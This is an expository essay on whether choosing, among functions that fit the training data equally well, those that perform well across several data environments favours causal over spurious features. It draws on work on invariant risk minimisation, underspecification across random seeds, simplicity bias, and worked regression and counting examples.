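# Selecting among functions that fit the training data by how they perform across environments: does it favour causal predictors?

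## Background: losses, environments, and causal and spurious features

In supervised learning, a program takes examples of inputs paired with labels and returns a function that predicts the label of a new input. The examples almost never determine a single function. Some functions that fit them rely on the causes of the label. Others rely on features that merely tend to occur with it, and these functions can fail badly when circumstances change. One proposal, with roots in both econometrics and machine learning, is to collect data under several distinct conditions and prefer the functions that do well under all of them. The idea is that causal relations, unlike accidental ones, should hold under every condition.

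Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures classifies them well but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. It reached a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

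### Loss, risk and the usual test

A predictor is a function f that maps an input x (a photograph) to a guess at the label y (cow or camel). A loss ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the guess is. For two animals it might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a numerical label, the squared difference is common. The risk of f is its expected loss on data from one distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

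We can't compute the expected loss over a distribution directly, because we have only a sample from it. We estimate it with the training loss, which is the average loss over the training sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default almost everywhere in machine learning, chooses the function with the lowest training loss among all those the model can express. It pools the training data, whatever source each example came from.

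A flexible enough function can reach a low training loss by memorising the examples. To detect this, practitioners hold out a random part of the data before training and measure the loss on it afterwards. The held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so this loss is a fair estimate of the risk on that distribution. But the test cannot detect the landscape shortcut, because the held-out pictures show pastures and deserts in the same proportions as the training pictures, and a function that uses only the grass will have a low loss on both.

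Bottou's lecture slides, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, give a similar example from a system that recognises actions in photographs. The system labels a picture of a person near a telephone as "giving a phone call" when the person is not making a call. In a typical collection of still images, people near telephones usually are making calls, so Bottou calls the algorithm "statistically correct" but says it misses the point.

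### Environments, and what shuffling throws away

An environment is a setting in which data are collected, such as a country, a hospital or an experiment, with its own distribution over inputs and labels. Many machine-learning papers use the term "domain" instead. A function f has a risk Rᵉ(f) in each environment e, which can be low in one environment and high in another.

In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in the first environment stand on grass, and 90% of those in the second, where the pictures were taken in a different country. If we also assume that camels stand on sand in the same proportions and that each country supplies 1,000 pictures, half of each animal, the rule "green means cow" misclassifies 20% of the pictures from the first country and 10% of those from the second. If we then shuffle the 2,000 pictures together and drop the record of where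 each came from, the rule misclassifies about 15% of them, and about 15% of any random portion, including the test set. That figure is accurate for the pooled pictures, but we have lost the information that the link between grass and cows was stronger in one country than in the other, which was the evidence in the data that the link can vary.

This kind of shuffling is common, and Bottou stresses that it is done by people rather than by nature. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST carefully shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling loses information about what was stable from writer to writer.

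In the slides, Bottou defines spurious correlations as those that one does not expect to hold in future use. Apart from knowledge of the subject, the only reason to expect this is that they did not always hold in the past. Such correlations can still appear in past data because their strength varies there. For example, still photographs of people near telephones mostly show calls. Films do too, but they also contain the frames just before and just after the call, so a regression on the stills and a regression on the film frames will give different answers.

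Not every way of splitting a data set yields useful environments. Two random halves share one distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting along an arbitrary variable can be worse, since it may create spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. Suppose someone sorts the pictures into a grass pile and a sand pile and treats these as two environments. A blurred outline that could be either animal is more likely to be a cow if it comes from the grass pile. The sorting alone has made the relation between shape and label differ between the piles.

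### Structural causal models and interventions

To say which relations ought to stay put, one needs a way of writing down what causes what. A structural causal model does this with a list of variables and one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents, plus a noise term that stands for everything left out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects produces the causal graph. A small graph is enough to show the difference that matters here:

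X₁ → Y → X₂

Y is the label, X₁ is a cause of it and X₂ is an effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies prediction from both cause and effect features. For the photographs, let X₁ be the animal's shape, Y the label "cow" or "camel", and X₂ the landscape. The arrow from Y to X₂ is plausible, since farmers put cows on grass. The arrow from X₁ to Y is a simplification, because an animal's outline does not make it a cow. The discussion of images below covers what is needed to justify it.

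An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match overrides the flame's equation, but the flame still cooks the meat in the usual way, and the gas knob stays where it was. In the cow example, driving the animal to the beach in a truck is an intervention. The encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential link to human action, so a drought that turns the pasture brown would also count.

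Intervening differs from observing. If a picture shows sand, it is probably a picture of a camel, but if a truck put the animal there regardless of its species, we can't infer the species from the sand. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(cow | sand) is low, while P(cow | do(sand)) is the overall proportion of cows.

Arjovsky and colleagues put numbers into the same graph:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

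X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the least-squares weights for each choice of inputs, and the mean squared errors that follow from the equations.

| Inputs | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

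Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments, but it also has by far the largest error in both. ERM on an equal pool of the two puts a weight of about 0.94 on X₂ and only 0.06 on X₁, which is the right choice for data like the training data. An intervention from the same paper fixes X₂ at one million. Y stays within a few units of zero, as before, because X₂ does not affect it. The pooled rule now predicts more than 900,000, while the rule that uses X₁ alone is no less accurate than before.

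A causal feature is an input that enters the mechanism producing the label, so it is a parent of the label in the graph. A spurious feature is an input whose association with the label can change between environments. That association can still be real and useful. For example, where cows stand on grass, a function that uses the grass predicts better. An input can also be neither causal nor spurious, such as an effect of the label that is tied to it by a mechanism that never changes in practice.

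### Modularity

The argument that predictions based on causes are stable across environments assumes modularity, which means that intervening on other variables leaves the mechanism that produces the label Y unchanged. The distribution of Y given its parents is then the same in every environment that arises from interventions on variables other than Y. Arjovsky and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption. They let the noise in Y vary within a finite range, as σ² does in the example above, and require only that the expected value of Y given its parents stay fixed.

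The assumption comes from economics. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) called a relation autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system, and credited the term to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. His example is a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, but it may break down when any working part changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. More formally, Haavelmo solved a system of m equations so that each dependent variable became a function of the outside variables alone. The solved system describes the data exactly as well as the original. But if one original equation is replaced, the other m − 1 still hold, while in general the whole solved system changes. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces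 the modern treatment of interventions to a procedure in Haavelmo's 1943 paper, which Strotz and Wold turned into "wiping out" an equation in 1960 and which later became Pearl's do-operator. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, brought a related assumption into machine learning: the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. They offer gene splicing as a plausible case, where the basic machinery is the same across species but the genomic sequences differ. A later overview, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), describes the early work on this problem as learning from several cause-and-effect data sets that share a mechanism but differ in their noise, in other words, from several environments.

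Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from observed constancy. Autonomy is about how well a relation would hold under hypothetical changes, while constancy in the data depends on which changes actually happened. The throttle relation will look like a law of physics to someone who has only driven on flat, dry roads, and the link between cows and grass will look just as firm in a data set from ten countries that all graze their cattle on pasture. Haavelmo did not think mathematics could tell autonomy from constancy. Finding autonomous relations, which he called an art, takes factual knowledge of the system.

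Some critics doubt that one mechanism in a real system can be changed without disturbing the others. Pearl names Nancy Cartwright, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil among those who object to changing one equation while holding the rest fixed. Cartwright worries that a policy may change many other things as well. Moving the photographers to the desert changes the landscape, but it may also bring a glare that makes people misread the animals' outlines, which would disturb the mechanism that produces the label. Pearl answers that one should describe the whole intervention, side effects included, and use the model to work out its effects. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it is not much help to someone who has pictures from two countries and no list of what differs between them. *A Theory of Structural Determination* instead defines structural equations so that any correct model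 is guaranteed to be modular. The question is then whether the model in hand is correct.

### What "causal" means when the input is an image

So far we have treated shape and landscape as given variables. But a photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and pixels do not cause one another. Arjovsky and colleagues say the causal relations hold between the real-world things that the camera captured. A causal feature of an image therefore has to be a function of the pixels that recovers one of those things, such as the outline of the animal. Which functions qualify depends on what the label records, and there are two views on that.

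Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention drives the hand movement that leaves the image. The label therefore causes the image, and the classifier infers the cause from its effect. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this line of research, classifiers more often seemed to solve problems of this kind. A photograph of a cow fits the same pattern if its label means the animal's species. The species causes the cow's shape and, through the farmer, the landscape behind it. Neither the shape nor the landscape is a parent of the label. Anatomy gives a cow its shape in every country, but the landscape depends on the habits of farmers and photographers.

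*Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue between two invented students, one of whom, Eric, takes the opposite view. He says most image classification is causal, because the label is an annotation that a person wrote after looking at the image. Often several people annotate the same image, to make the label as close to deterministic as possible. If annotators work in the same way everywhere, the probability of a label given an image hardly varies between environments. On this view, the arrow from shape to label in the three-variable graph is correct, since the animal's outline causes the annotator to write "cow". The arrow from label to landscape is wrong, because writing "cow" does not affect the landscape. Landscape and annotation are correlated only because both depend on the species. The landscape is still a spurious feature, since that correlation can change and putting the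 same cow in a different field would not change the annotation.

Eric's description seems more accurate for photographs that people labelled by eye, because it matches how the labels were produced. But the annotator saw the whole picture, including the grass, so strictly speaking the whole picture caused the label. Calling the shape causal and the grass spurious is a further claim about which parts of the picture the annotator responded to, though an uncontroversial one for cows and camels.

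Irma, the other student, replies with a case in which the label is not an annotation. The input is an X-ray, and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, so no one produced the label by looking at the image. If the labels had instead been a radiologist's written opinions of the same X-rays, they would have been annotations. Two data sets with identical images can therefore differ in the direction of causation.

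## How functions with the same loss can differ on new data

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A function that uses the animal's shape and one that uses the landscape will then fit the photographs equally well, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. The two functions would classify a cow on a beach differently, but the training set contains no photographs of cows on beaches.

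### The low-loss set

A little algebra shows how wide the choice is. Write y = 1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel. Let s be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let g be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Consider functions of the form f = a·s + b·g. In these photographs s and g always equal y, so f fits every one of them exactly whenever

a + b = 1

The equation a + b = 1 has two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. With a = 1 and b = 0, f uses only the shape. With a = 0 and b = 1, it uses only the landscape, and a = 3 with b = −2 fits just as well. For a cow on a beach (s = 1, g = −1), these three functions return 1, −1 and 5. More photographs from the same pastures and deserts would only repeat the same equation. A photograph of a cow on a beach would add the equation a − b = 1, leaving a = 1 and b = 0 as the only solution.

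D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the same analogy of a linear system with more unknowns than independent equations. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

With real data the fit is rarely exact, so the definition needs a tolerance. Let F be the set of functions the model can express, L(f) the loss of f on the data, and L_min the lowest loss that any function in F reaches. The low-loss set is

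F_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L_min + ε }

for some small ε. Most of the literature calls it the Rashomon set, a name that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces to Leo Breiman in 2001. Its members can differ in several ways, and the one that matters for causal prediction is which inputs they rely on. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity".

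*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that for linear models the set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. If shape and landscape disagree in only a few photographs, the ellipsoid is long and thin, and stretches in the direction that trades a against b. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that for most other models, listing the whole set is intractable. Researchers usually train the same model several times with small variations and compare the results. This finds only the functions that their training procedure reaches, so it tends to understate how varied the set is.

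### Two simple models

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of size N into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D

where S is the number of susceptible people, β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately.

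The values β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the equations imply that the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. They generated the data from the model itself, so model error does not explain the difference. The pair of values that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

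Their genetic example is closer to the question of causal features. A polygenic risk score is usually a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants almost always occur together, which makes it hard to tell the variant that affects the trait from its neighbours. Researchers often group such variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data on a mostly British population to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. The scores' errors were similar on other British participants but varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The scores' rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135). A neighbour can replace the causal variant as a predictor only as long as the two occur together, and how often they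 do so may differ between populations.

### Changing only the random seed

When a neural network is trained, a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, typically fixes the network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the examples. Nobody expects the seed to matter for what the network is supposed to do, so D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks with different seeds and checked that they scored about the same on ordinary held-out data. They then gave the networks stress tests, which evaluate them on inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

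For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies, both in percentage points.

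| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varies more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary ImageNet test, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet. Average accuracy also doesn't capture all of the disagreement between copies. Two copies give different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51% of ObjectNet pictures. A copy's score on the ordinary test was little help in predicting its score on corrupted images, so choosing the copy with the best held-out accuracy would not reliably have found a robust one.

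D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random initialisation. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The stress test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and small samples vary more by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two of the copies on how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras and clearly different on the fifth. If we treat each camera as an environment, these two networks behaved alike in every training environment but differed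 in a new one.

The widest spread comes from a study of language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, then a leading language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and the same training data, the MNLI data set. They differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93% of the labels on average.

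In MNLI, a sentence made up of words from another sentence often follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The stress test, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 copies, with a mean of 19%. Across all pairs with misleading word overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the more and less successful copies in separate basins of the loss surface, meaning that they are different solutions rather than slightly better and worse versions of one.

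D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. Both seeds mattered, and accuracy on MNLI was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.27).

These experiments show that functions with nearly equal loss can rely on different features, but not that any of them relies on the right ones. The best of the 100 BERT copies did barely better than guessing on examples with misleading word overlap, and the average ResNet-50 copy misclassified four in five pixelated images. Choosing well among such copies would help, but perhaps not very much. Some methods train several different low-loss models to widen the choice.

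Recent work confirms that random seeds affect performance, though mostly on ordinary tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found large differences in accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This differs from McCoy's finding, because runs that already differ on ordinary data are not tied on loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs that differed only in seed was about twice the variance due to the limited size of the test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that differences between seeds increase the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

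*MERGE* (2025) stress-tested sentence-inference models on several minimally reworded versions of each problem. Most of the models fell below their original accuracy when a problem counted as solved only if they got more than about half of its versions right. But this compares different models, not reruns of one. None of these studies repeats McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment on a current large model. Cost is probably one reason, since *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. The direct evidence therefore comes mainly from studies published in 2019 and 2020.

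### When loss ties and when it favours the wrong function

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can fail on new data. In an underspecified case, a function that relies on the right features reaches the same loss on the training distribution as one that relies on spurious features, so selecting by loss allows the right function but does not favour it. In a structural-conflict case, using the spurious feature lowers the loss, so the right function is in the low-loss set only if ε is large enough to include functions that are noticeably worse on the training distribution.

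Surgical ink is an example of conflict. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they suspect is cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a diagnostic network that relied heavily on these marks. If the doctor knew something the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history, the ink carries information about the diagnosis that is nowhere else in the image, and the best possible predictor on such photographs has to use it. That predictor is no help to a clinic that wants a diagnosis before any doctor has drawn on the skin. Retraining with another seed or adding more photographs of the same kind would not fix this. The regression example in the previous section is also a conflict, because in both environments, predicting the label from its cause and its effect, rather than from its cause alone, cut the error from 10 or more to less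 than 1.

One underspecified case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The records show when staff took each blood sample and which tests they ordered, and both depend partly on ward routine, which other hospitals may not share. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, the versions' normalised area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well they rank patients by risk, ranged from 34.59 to 36.61. When the researchers shifted the times of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

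In a further, preliminary result, a version trained without time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test, which suggests a tie here. The other versions used the time of day but didn't need it to reach a low loss. Deleting a suspect feature and retraining is a useful rough check in general. If the loss stays the same, the case is underspecified with respect to that feature. If the loss goes up, the feature carried information that the remaining inputs could not replace, and if the feature is also spurious, there is a conflict.

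Whether two features give the same training loss depends on the data. If the photographs are sharp and every cow stands on grass, a function that uses the cow's shape and one that uses the landscape have the same loss. If many of the outlines are blurred, the grass helps to classify the blurred cows, so a function that ignores it has a higher loss. If the outlines are sharp and some cows stand on sand, the function that uses shape has the lower loss, but even then training does not always find it.

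### Which low-loss function training returns

Among functions with low loss, training tends to find simple ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how strong this tendency is. In the paper, a feature counts as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

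Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. They then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, but the networks could no longer tell the classes apart when the digits were shuffled. The networks did not use the photographs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. On synthetic data, networks used one simple feature and none of the 249 complex ones, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and data with one simple and one more complex feature, both fully predictive, gradient descent puts nearly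 all the weight on the simple one.

The bias can lead a network to use a simple feature even when a complex one is more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature. They reached 98% to nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, presumably by memorising many of the noisy examples, but only about 95% on held-out data. Networks of the same size scored 100% on held-out data when the simple feature was absent. A network could likewise learn the grass rule even if some cows stood on sand and shape predicted the label better.

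Researchers call reliance on such easy features shortcut learning. Simplicity bias explains shortcut learning only if spurious features tend to be the simple ones, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise. This is plausible for a green background but less so for a subtle property of a hospital's scanner. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias more rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and noted that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, where it is easier to say what the features are.

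Shah's networks used the same feature every time, whereas McCoy's varied with the seed. A difference in simplicity may explain this: training reliably selects the simplest feature when it is much simpler than the rest, but the choice depends on the seed when the candidates are closer in simplicity. This also complicates D'Amour's diagnosis. Retrained copies that fail in different ways are good evidence of underspecification, but if they all fail in the same way, the cause may be a conflict or a tie that simplicity bias always breaks in favour of the same feature. On HANS pairs with a passive sentence, all 100 BERT copies scored between 0% and 4%, which alone is not enough to identify the cause.

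Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will move from one feature to another. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. You first send a function, which costs K bits, and then corrections wherever its predictions fall short, which cost d extra bits per example on average. The total is

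K + N·d

and the theory is that networks tend to learn the function with the smallest total. With few examples the cost of the function dominates, so a simple one wins even if it predicts less well. With many examples the corrections dominate. A more complex robust function takes over from a simple spurious one once N exceeds

(K_robust − K_spurious) / (d_spurious − d_robust)

If the robust function costs 1,000 bits more and saves 0.4 bits per example, the switch comes at 2,500 examples.

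More varied environments make the spurious feature a worse predictor on the pooled data, which raises d_spurious and makes the switch come earlier. Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. In one environment, high digits tended to be red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed. When a quarter of the examples came from the second environment, colour alone was right 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and networks trained on more relied on the shape of the digit. In an equal mix, colour alone would not predict the class. The experiments used only two environments, so they tested the effect of changing the balance between environments, not of adding new ones.

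In their other experiment, the robust function, which uses shape, did not have the lowest loss. They flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could be right at most 85% of the time, and mixed the two environments equally. They also added a small watermark to each image, drawn from 50 patterns in one environment and 50 different patterns in the other. A network that memorises the patterns can identify the environment, and the colour then gives the label exactly. At moderate sample sizes the networks relied on shape. With more data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in an environment with new patterns. More data therefore did harm, whereas it had helped in the first experiment, where the robust function had the lowest loss.

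Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. That is impressive, but Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each function from how quickly the same kind of network learned when only one feature was informative. So the theory uses how quickly a network learns each feature separately to predict which one it will use when they appear together. The networks were also small, with only two hidden layers. They moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sharp switch. Most real features are also harder to separate than a colour and a watermark.

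## The argument for selecting by performance in every environment

A function that recognises cows by their shape and one that relies on the grass around them may fit the training data equally well. Photographs from several countries may separate the two, because we can check which functions classify well in all of them. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument, in which causal and spurious features may look equally important within one environment, but a model's reliance on the spurious ones becomes unstable across environments. The argument has five premises.

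1. The low-loss set contains functions that use causal features as well as functions that use spurious ones.
2. The mechanism that produces the label from its causes is the same in every environment.
3. The relations between the spurious features and the label differ among the training environments.
4. The rule for selecting a function detects that difference.
5. Future environments vary in the same ways as the training environments.

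The first four premises are meant to show that the selected function doesn't depend on any relation that varied during training. The fifth is needed because a relation that stayed constant in training could still change later.

### Is there a causal function to find?

There is good evidence that low-loss sets contain functions that rely on different features. *Predicting is not Understanding* presents a method for finding such functions, which trains several models on one data set and pushes them to respond to different changes in the input. The models all fit the training distribution well, and some used predictive features that ordinary ERM had not used.

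A low-loss set with varied members may still lack a causal one. If the label depends on the square of its cause and the model class contains only linear functions, no function in the class captures the mechanism. A structural conflict is worse, because the causal function can be in the model class and still have a high loss. In the earlier regression example, the margin ε would have to exceed 9 for the low-loss set to include the causal rule, and the set would then include many bad rules too. One reply is to search the whole model class for functions that pass some test of stability, and use loss only to choose among those. This gives up the first premise and makes the argument depend more heavily on the test.

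The second premise is the modularity assumption, which *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) makes for both training and test environments. But a fixed mechanism doesn't guarantee a fixed relation between the label and its recorded causes. Suppose a patient's score is Y = X₁ + H, and hospitals record X₁ but not H. If H is independent of X₁ and averages 0 in one hospital and 3 in another, the best prediction from X₁ is X₁ in the first hospital and X₁ + 3 in the second.

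In this example, a researcher can at least detect the failure by looking for a single rule based on X₁ that is best in both hospitals, because none exists. When violations are small, so that the data approximately fit one causal graph, Arjovsky (2021) argues in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that a method which penalises departures from stability can still return an approximately stable rule. A method that relies on strict hypothesis tests may instead identify no variables as causal.

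### Four meanings of "does well everywhere"

Whether a selection rule detects unstable relations depends on what "does well in every environment" means. The literature uses at least four conditions for this. In the table, Φ(x) denotes the features a function extracts from the input x.

| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low worst-case risk | The largest of the risks Rᵉ(f) is as small as possible |
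| Equal risk | Rᵉ(f) is the same in every environment |
| One optimal rule | A single rule w, applied to Φ(x), has the lowest risk that any rule applied to Φ(x) can have, in every environment |
| Same conditional distribution | The distribution of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment |

Arjovsky and colleagues define an invariant predictor as one whose rule for predicting the label from the features is optimal in every environment. For squared error, this means that the expected label given the features is the same in every environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) aims for equal risk across environments, and calls features "equipredictive" if the distribution of the label given those features is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction, a method for measured variables, tests a version of that condition.

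Some of these conditions can hold while others fail, even in simple cases. Suppose one country supplies more blurred photographs than another. A classifier that uses the animal's outline makes more mistakes in that country, so its risks are unequal. But a given outline is just as likely to be a cow in either country, so the outline satisfies both of the conditions on features. Now suppose the label is a number whose expected value given the features is the same in every environment, but whose scatter around that value varies. One rule is then optimal everywhere for squared error, although the conditional distribution changes.

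Functions that predict nothing useful can also satisfy most of the conditions. If each country supplies equal numbers of cows and camels, a classifier that guesses at random has equal risk in every country. If the average label is the same in every environment, always predicting that average is optimal in each one among rules that use no features. Researchers therefore also require low training loss, but this may still not single out a good function. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case with two invariant predictors, in which the one with the lower training loss has the higher worst-case risk over all environments.

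### A case that low loss can settle

Take a label that its cause determines exactly, and a second feature that follows the label in one environment and reverses it in the other:

Y = X₁ in both environments

X₂ = Y in environment 1

X₂ = −Y in environment 2

Let Y have mean zero, and consider the rules aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂. In environment 1 both features equal Y, so every one of these rules predicts Y perfectly, whatever the value of a. This is the underspecified case. In environment 2 the same rule predicts

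aY − (1 − a)Y = (2a − 1)Y

which misses the label by 2(1 − a)Y. Its mean squared error is

4(1 − a)² Var(Y)

and this is zero only for a = 1. Low loss in both environments therefore leaves only the causal rule, and within this family all four meanings of "does well everywhere" agree on it.

ERM on the pooled data also selects the same function, since an average of two losses is zero only if both are. This doesn't require knowing which environment each example came from, only that the data include examples in which the two features disagree. Arjovsky calls a problem "realizable" if the expected label given the whole input is the same in every environment. For such problems, ERM finds the right function if the environments cover the same range of inputs and the data and model capacity are unlimited.

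Actual training has limited data and capacity. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* notes that training stops once the pooled loss is low enough, when the network may still rely on spurious patterns it learned early. Marty and colleagues found a preference for simple rules in small samples, which adds to the problem.

Environments also have to differ by enough to matter. If X₂ equals cY in environment 2, the loss there is

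(1 − c)²(1 − a)² Var(Y)

Suppose we accept any rule whose loss is at most 1% of Var(Y). When the second feature reverses (c = −1), a must lie between 0.95 and 1.05 for a rule to be accepted. When the feature weakens slightly (c = 0.9), a can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, so we would accept even a rule that ignores the cause (a = 0).

### How many environments it takes

A rough count shows why one might expect several environments to succeed where two fail. It is an illustration, not a theorem. Suppose that K spurious functions have low loss in the first environment, and that each has low loss in any new environment with probability q, independently from one environment to the next. On average, the number that survive m new environments is

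K·qᵐ

With 1,000 spurious functions, q = 0.5 and m = 10, about one spurious function survives on average. The causal function also survives, provided that it has low loss in every environment. The result is sensitive to q. If each spurious function passes a new environment with probability q = 0.9, about 349 of the 1,000 survive ten environments, and it takes 66 environments to bring the average below one.

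The count requires a function's success in one environment to be independent of its success in the next, though the functions needn't be independent of one another. A shared bias breaks this assumption. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 functions rely on a bias that is present in every environment, while the other 500 fail in any new one. The average pass rate is still one half, but the first new environment eliminates 500 functions and later ones eliminate none.

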